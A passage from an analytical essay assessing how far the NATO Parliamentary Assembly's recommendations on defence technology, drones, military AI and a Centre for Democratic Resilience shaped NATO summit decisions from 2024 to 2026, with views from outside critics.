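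Resolution 493, adopted the same day, concerns technology and trade. In it, the Assembly asked Allies to coordinate export controls on new technologies with civil and military uses, much as it had four years earlier in Resolution 465. The repetition suggests that legislators did not think Allies had done enough. The Assembly also asked them to support NATO's efforts to adopt new technologies and establish principles of responsible use, both of which were already NATO policy.

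### The Hague 2025: the closest match

Declaration 496, which the Assembly adopted on 26 May 2025, contains 32 requests to the leaders who would meet in The Hague a month later. One request was to "agree on an ambitious Rapid Adoption Action Plan" so that Allies would take up innovative technologies faster. Leaders endorsed a plan of that name at the summit.

This request matches a summit decision more exactly than any other technology request in these years. It does well on timing and specificity but almost certainly fails on originality. Thirty-two governments could hardly have drafted and agreed such a plan in thirty days. The Assembly also used the plan's exact title, which suggests that legislators knew NATO was already preparing it.

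The idea behind the plan also predated the Assembly's recommendation. In Washington in July 2024, leaders adopted a pledge on industrial capacity that included faster adoption of new technologies. That November, in Resolution 494, the Assembly asked Allies to deliver on NATO's "recent defence innovation initiatives", but it did not recommend a plan for rapid adoption until the following spring.

Other requests in Declaration 496 closely follow the Washington pledge. Leaders had promised to increase "large scale, multinational procurement", and the Assembly asked for this in the same words. It also repeated the pledge's language on using NATO standards to improve "interoperability and interchangeability", but added a request for a plan to put those standards into practice. The declaration's opening paragraphs mention the pledge, so the wording almost certainly came from it.

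In Declaration 490, the Assembly asked leaders to reduce and eliminate obstacles to defence trade and investment between Allies. Six weeks later, leaders at the Washington summit used nearly identical wording, but they promised to *continue* removing those obstacles, so their commitment predated the summit and probably the Assembly's request too. They took up the subject again in The Hague, and that autumn the Assembly cited their promise when it asked Allies to keep working on it.

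Declaration 496, the Assembly's main declaration for the next summit, does not mention AI. Six months earlier, the Assembly had made ten requests on military AI to governments and parliaments. Governments could still have acted on those requests, but the Assembly did not use its most direct opportunity to press Allied leaders for them.

### Ankara 2026: drones, a cloud and AI models

When NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, they wrote in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) that they were "adopting powerful AI models" and developing a "warfighting cloud", meaning shared computing for military data. They also listed uncrewed systems, such as drones, among the capabilities they were investing in.

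The cloud is relevant to Resolution 495, in which the Assembly had asked Allies to deal with mismatched data and poorly integrated systems. However, the resolution had not proposed a cloud, and the concern predated it. NATO's Rob Murray had raised the concern with Assembly members in 2020, and leaders at the Madrid summit had promised a faster digital transformation.

The rest of Resolution 495 has no counterpart in the declaration. Leaders did not set a minimum level of AI adaptation for every Ally or promise a dialogue with the EU about AI documents. They did not mention responsible use either, although they had in Brussels, Madrid and Washington. The declaration has only six paragraphs, so the omission does not mean that NATO has dropped its principles. Still, the Assembly had asked leaders both to adopt AI and to govern it, and the declaration covers only adoption.

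Some of the summit's main technology decisions appear only in a separate list of announcements, not in the declaration. According to NATO (2026), Allies agreed to invest more than $40 billion in counter-drone capabilities over five years. They also endorsed an Innovation Scale-Up Package to guide the adoption of new technology and launched a "Front Door for Industry" to improve NATO's dealings with innovators.

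The Assembly had addressed drones nine months earlier in Resolution 503, of 13 October 2025, which contains eight requests on uncrewed warfare. Several are general, and one repeats word for word a request in Resolution 495 for a coherent framework on governance and ethics. In request (d), the most original, the Assembly asked Allies to let soldiers deal directly with the developers of uncrewed systems, to expand production quickly, and to place 3D printers near the front to make parts.

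The Front Door for Industry somewhat resembles the Assembly's proposal, since both aim to bring armed forces and innovators closer together. But the Assembly wanted contact between soldiers and developers, while NATO described a better way for innovators to engage with the Alliance. Leaders also promised in the declaration to expand manufacturing capacity, but for the defence industry in general.

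The counter-drone investment, the largest of these decisions, matches the Assembly's recommendations less closely. In the opening paragraphs of Resolution 503, the Assembly noted that attack drones are much cheaper than the interceptors used against them, and it encouraged more joint exercises. None of the resolution's eight requests was for a counter-drone programme or a sum of money. Resolution 492 of 2024, on air and missile defence, is a slightly closer forerunner, because in it the Assembly asked Allies to acquire "lower-tier capabilities" against less powerful airborne threats.

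Russian violations of Allied airspace are also a more obvious explanation for the investment. Governments that had watched Russian drones threaten their own territory knew without the Assembly's advice that they lacked defences. When the Assembly met in October 2025, it condemned the violations and welcomed Eastern Sentry, NATO's operation in response.

The Assembly had two further opportunities to influence the summit. Its members met the North Atlantic Council on 16 February 2026, at the start of two days of committee meetings in Brussels that brought together 150 parliamentarians. The discussions covered the Assembly's priorities for the year and the implementation of NATO decisions before Ankara, according to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly (2026). A meeting at that stage could have affected the preparations, but showing that it did would require a record of what members proposed and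 what officials did with it.

The second opportunity came on 1 June 2026, when the Assembly adopted a declaration called "Supporting a quantum leap in deterrence and defence", as reported in BNS's *NATO PA adopted the Declaration* (2026). The "quantum leap" is a figure of speech and does not refer to quantum technology. NATO ambassadors had approved a text for the summit by the week before leaders met, and the final declaration confirmed what Reuters had reported from it, according to Al Arabiya's *NATO allies confirm ‘ironclad commitment’ to collective defense in summit declaration* (2026). That left about a month between the Assembly's vote and the ambassadors' approval, which was enough time to change a sentence but very little in which to design an innovation package or find $40 billion for counter-drone systems.

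The Assembly next met in full in Berlin in November. In *У Берліні розпочалася сесія ПА НАТО* (2026), the Ukrainian news agency UNN listed air defence, defence budgets, infrastructure and support for Ukraine as subjects for the session. Anything members adopted there came more than four months after Ankara, so it could affect only later summits.

Mark Rutte, who succeeded Stoltenberg as Secretary General in October 2024, addressed the session on 23 November. He reported on progress in Ankara, including "billions flowing in" for new defence contracts, and reminded his audience that "the power of the purse is the purview of parliaments", according to The Brussels Times' *Rutte stresses NATO progress in Parliamentary Assembly speech* (2026). The Assembly itself does not have that power, which belongs to the delegates' national parliaments.

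## What outside observers say about an advisory parliament

Some critics of NATO think legislators have very little say in the Alliance, so they would not be surprised that the Assembly left so few traces in summit decisions on technology. The usual reply is that members exert their influence at home, where they vote on defence budgets and question ministers. If so, comparing recommendations with summit declarations would miss much of what the Assembly does.

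### No obligation to respond

Leona Alleslev, the Canadian politician who later wrote Resolution 465, said in Canada's parliament on 8 February 2018 that when the Assembly submits its recommendations, "there's no real obligation on NATO's part to respond or to incorporate" them (openparliament.ca, 2018).

The Secretary General replies in writing by custom, not obligation, and the Assembly cannot impose its own rules on the North Atlantic Council. The replies of 2012 and 2020 also fit Alleslev's description, since both Secretaries General skipped some requests without explanation.

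Alleslev was speaking only "from a formal perspective" while asking whether things should change, and she did not say that recommendations were useless. Two years later she wrote a resolution with eleven requests, so she presumably thought NATO or its members might act on some of them.

### Decisions behind closed doors

Ian Davis, the founding director of the independent monitoring group NATO Watch, wanted a stronger democratic mandate for the Assembly and more openness about how its members are selected. He also called for a NATO policy on access to information, with an independent body to hear appeals when officials refuse a request. He made these proposals when NATO had 28 members, so they date from before mid-2017.

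Davis's later account of the Madrid summit, *Summit prepares ground for ‘NATOisation of Europe’* (2022), illustrates the problem. It reports that leaders held their Council meetings in private, apart from some opening remarks, so he had to fill the gaps with official statements, press reports and his own organisation's knowledge.

According to *NATO members mull secret plans for responding to Russia attack* (2023), an opinion article in the American foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft, leaders at the Vilnius summit were about to approve thousands of pages of secret military plans that no parliamentary body had examined. None of the 31 member states, according to the article, systematically scrutinised NATO proposals before summits, and parliaments reviewed decisions afterwards only sporadically. An earlier article in Responsible Statecraft (2023) listed weak parliamentary and public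 oversight among four failings in NATO's accountability.

The first article gives no country-by-country comparison to support the sweeping claim about all 31 countries. Its main example, war plans, is a hard case because most governments would keep them from most legislators. An innovation fund or a set of AI principles is much less sensitive, and parliaments could discuss either fairly openly before a summit.

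Still, the criticism may help explain the Assembly's record on technology. Legislators who have not seen a draft cannot propose changes to it, and their safest request is for something NATO has already announced. Many of the Assembly's technology requests were of this kind. But members' use of the Rapid Adoption Action Plan's exact title before the Hague summit suggests that they have some advance knowledge of NATO's plans.

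Secrecy also makes influence harder to rule out. If an ambassador took an idea from an Assembly resolution and argued for it in the Council, the public would probably never find out.

The article calls for each country to set up a parliamentary committee on NATO to sift draft proposals, take evidence from NATO officials and force debates on important plans. Each parliament would also hold an annual debate on the "Status of NATO". These reforms would strengthen national parliaments rather than the Assembly, because legislators already have real power there.

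### Budgets and national governments

Two Secretaries General have told the Assembly how much NATO depends on parliaments for money. In a 2018 speech in Warsaw, published by NATO, Jens Stoltenberg said that the Alliance was "totally dependent" on members making the right decisions at home. Mark Rutte made the same point in Berlin in November 2026 when he spoke of the power of the purse. According to The Brussels Times, he also listed sustained defence investment and higher industrial production among NATO's priorities.

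This power is real, but neither man was inviting legislators to redesign NATO's plans. Stoltenberg asked them to keep NATO high on the national agenda and make sure they were "implementing the different NATO decisions". He wanted parliaments to take up NATO's ideas, whereas a recommendation is meant to bring parliamentarians' ideas to NATO.

The political scientist Trine Flockhart has studied the Assembly as a place of socialisation, where people develop shared norms by working together. Such influence could matter a great deal without changing the text of a summit declaration. It would also help explain why legislators so often ask for what NATO is already doing.

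Members carry the Assembly's views home. On 22 June 2023, three weeks before the Vilnius summit, the American delegate Ann Wagner told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives that members at the Assembly's spring session in Luxembourg had discussed making 2% of GDP a floor for defence spending. She said she hoped the United States would argue for this in Vilnius. An official had already described a 2% floor as the American position earlier in the hearing, so Wagner was urging her government to do what it already planned. She also seemed unsure what to call the Assembly, describing it as "the Alliance's legislative, I guess, advisory body".

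A stronger example on technology would be a member who took a specific Assembly proposal home and got it into a law, a budget or a government's negotiating position. Neither the congressional records nor the Assembly documents discussed here contain such an example. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because a proper search would have to cover the budget debates and committee papers of 32 parliaments.

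The NATO Innovation Fund would be a good place to start looking for evidence of the Assembly's influence. Davis reports that 22 of NATO's then 30 member states launched it in Madrid. Each government could therefore choose whether to join, and a delegate who had voted for Resolution 465 could have pressed a hesitant finance ministry to take part. A record of such an argument in the minutes of a national budget committee would be better evidence of influence than anything in the summit declarations.

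### Speaking to leaders directly

The Assembly's President also speaks at summits. At the 2024 Washington summit, according to the Assembly, Gerald Connolly addressed the Allied leaders' first meeting, which was closed to NATO's partners. He and several colleagues also met Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and talked informally with other leaders. The day before the summit, the American delegation hosted representatives of all 32 Allied parliaments and Ukraine's, including 23 speakers of parliament.

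Organisers planned a similar parliamentary meeting at Istanbul's Dolmabahçe Palace before the Ankara summit. The programme included a visit to Baykar, Türkiye's leading drone maker, according to Daily Sabah's *NATO lawmakers set to have own summit before Ankara event*.

Few advisory bodies have this much access to heads of government, but a speech at the summit itself comes very late to change what leaders will sign. A President can use the speech to put an idea on the agenda for later years, as Connolly tried to do with a proposal unrelated to technology.

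### The Centre for Democratic Resilience

Since 2019 the Assembly has asked NATO to create a Centre for Democratic Resilience at its headquarters. The centre would collect and share advice on protecting democratic institutions, and help members, partners and would-be members on request.

This proposal tests the Assembly's power better than any of its technology requests, because it is too specific to be confused with another decision and seems to have been the Assembly's own idea. Connolly told the US House of Representatives that he first proposed the centre in a 2019 paper on NATO's 70th anniversary, and the Assembly endorsed it that October in Resolution 457.

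The Assembly then campaigned persistently for the centre. According to its *Defending Democracies*, it set up a working group in April 2021 to refine the idea, with input from a dozen independent experts and NATO officials. It endorsed the centre in 14 resolutions in about four years. Its *Selected Documents*, which lists texts calling for the centre, even includes a 2022 resolution on climate change.

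Members also won over the American government. The American delegation wrote to the secretaries of state and defence to ask for the Biden administration's support for the centre. When the Assembly met the North Atlantic Council in February 2022, Julie Smith, the American ambassador to NATO, argued forcefully for the centre, and several other ambassadors joined her. Connolly described these events in the Congressional Record's *Upholding the Founding Democratic Principles of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (2022) and said the administration had "followed up on our recommendation".

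Connolly was speaking on 5 April 2022 in support of a House resolution that he and Michael Turner had introduced. It urged the US President to press for the centre within NATO and vote for it. Connolly wanted the House to pass the resolution in time for the Assembly's meeting in Athens that weekend and the Madrid summit in June. He was using his position in Congress to strengthen a proposal he was also promoting as the Assembly's President.

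The next month, Connolly told the Assembly's Standing Committee that the United States had sent the other Allies a paper on the centre and that 18 ambassadors had signed the proposal. He urged members to follow up with their own governments and said that, if NATO agreed, the centre would be a significant legacy from the Assembly (NATO Parliamentary Assembly, *Summary of the Meeting of the Standing Committee*, 2022).

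This is documented influence on a national position. Connolly had an interest in crediting the Assembly, but the letter, the ambassador's speech and the American paper were all specific actions that came after the Assembly's request. No comparable sequence is on record for any of the Assembly's technology proposals.

NATO leaders nevertheless left the centre out of the new Strategic Concept in June 2022. That September the NATO Parliamentary Assembly wrote that the proposal had "near-unanimous support among Allied governments". Eighteen of the 30 member governments had signed, so the staff's description goes further than the signatures, although some of the other 12 may have supported the centre without signing. Connolly asked leaders for the centre again in Washington in 2024, but they still did not create it.

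### Who objected, and why

The Assembly has not publicly named the governments that opposed the centre. *The World Needs NATO in the Arena* (Turner and Connolly, 2024), an article for NATO's magazine before the Washington summit, refers only to "countries opposed", which suggests there was more than one. It says that Allies could resolve their differences.

Critics had accused the Hungarian and Polish governments of weakening democratic institutions, but that reputation is a risky basis for guessing that either opposed the centre. In the House debate, Andy Harris, a Republican congressman, complained that the resolution's reference to "proponents of illiberalism" was aimed at these two countries, although he did not object to the centre itself. Turner replied that Hungary's ambassador to NATO openly supported the centre and that Poland did too. Either government could have changed its mind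 later.

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Debunking Misconceptions About a Centre for Democratic Resilience* answers eight objections to the centre without saying who raised them. Some concern sovereignty, cost, or the danger of exposing the Alliance's weaknesses. Another is that other institutions already deal with democracy. Stoltenberg made much the same argument in 2020, when he declined the Assembly's separate request for a NATO structure to monitor democracy in member countries.

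The Assembly's main answer is that the centre would have very few permanent staff, help only countries that asked, and never judge whether an Ally was meeting democratic standards. But in the House resolution, Connolly and Turner included "monitoring and identifying challenges to democracy" among the centre's purposes, so a government worried about outside criticism could reasonably have wondered which description was accurate.

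Making the centre weaker also leads to the opposite complaint, that a voluntary body would achieve nothing. The Assembly replies that informal exchanges can work well on sensitive subjects and that the centre would send a political signal. This is plausible, but the practical benefits sound rather modest for something every Ally must approve.

The expert group on NATO 2030 had recommended a "centre of excellence" for democratic resilience, which could have been a compromise. NATO accredits such centres, but they operate outside its command structure and seldom include every Ally, so a group of willing countries could probably have set one up without the others. The Assembly rejected this because it did not want NATO to outsource a founding principle. It insisted on a centre at headquarters, which was harder to get.

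There is no sign that NATO had created the centre by late 2026, though the last clear evidence of its status is from 2024. The Assembly has kept working on the subject, and reports that in October 2025 it adopted a resolution on protecting democratic societies from foreign interference.

### Why technology may be different

NATO's consensus rule can defeat proposals with far more powerful sponsors than the Assembly. In 2003, three Allies blocked Turkey's request for plans to defend it against a possible Iraqi attack, according to the Atlantic Council's *NATO’s decision process has an Achilles’ heel*. Jack (2026) reports in *Turkey holds up NATO’s €27B fuel pipeline revamp deal* that in July 2026 Turkey itself refused to approve a €27 billion upgrade of NATO's fuel pipelines, two weeks after Rutte had said a deal was imminent. The failure of the centre therefore doesn't mean that governments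 ignored the Assembly, since a large majority may have agreed with it without reaching consensus.

Technology programmes face less of this resistance because an accelerator or a fund brings money and contracts to a country's companies, whereas a centre for democratic resilience might embarrass its government at home. An Ally can also let a programme go ahead without joining it, as eight did when the others launched the Innovation Fund. The Assembly could therefore have helped a technology proposal by persuading a few interested governments, without having to win over a determined opponent.

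But proposals that are easy to agree on also tend to have many other supporters. The Innovation Fund, for example, might well have gone ahead without the Assembly. If leaders had created the democracy centre, the Assembly would have had a strong claim to the credit, because that idea was clearly its own in a way that none of its technology proposals are.
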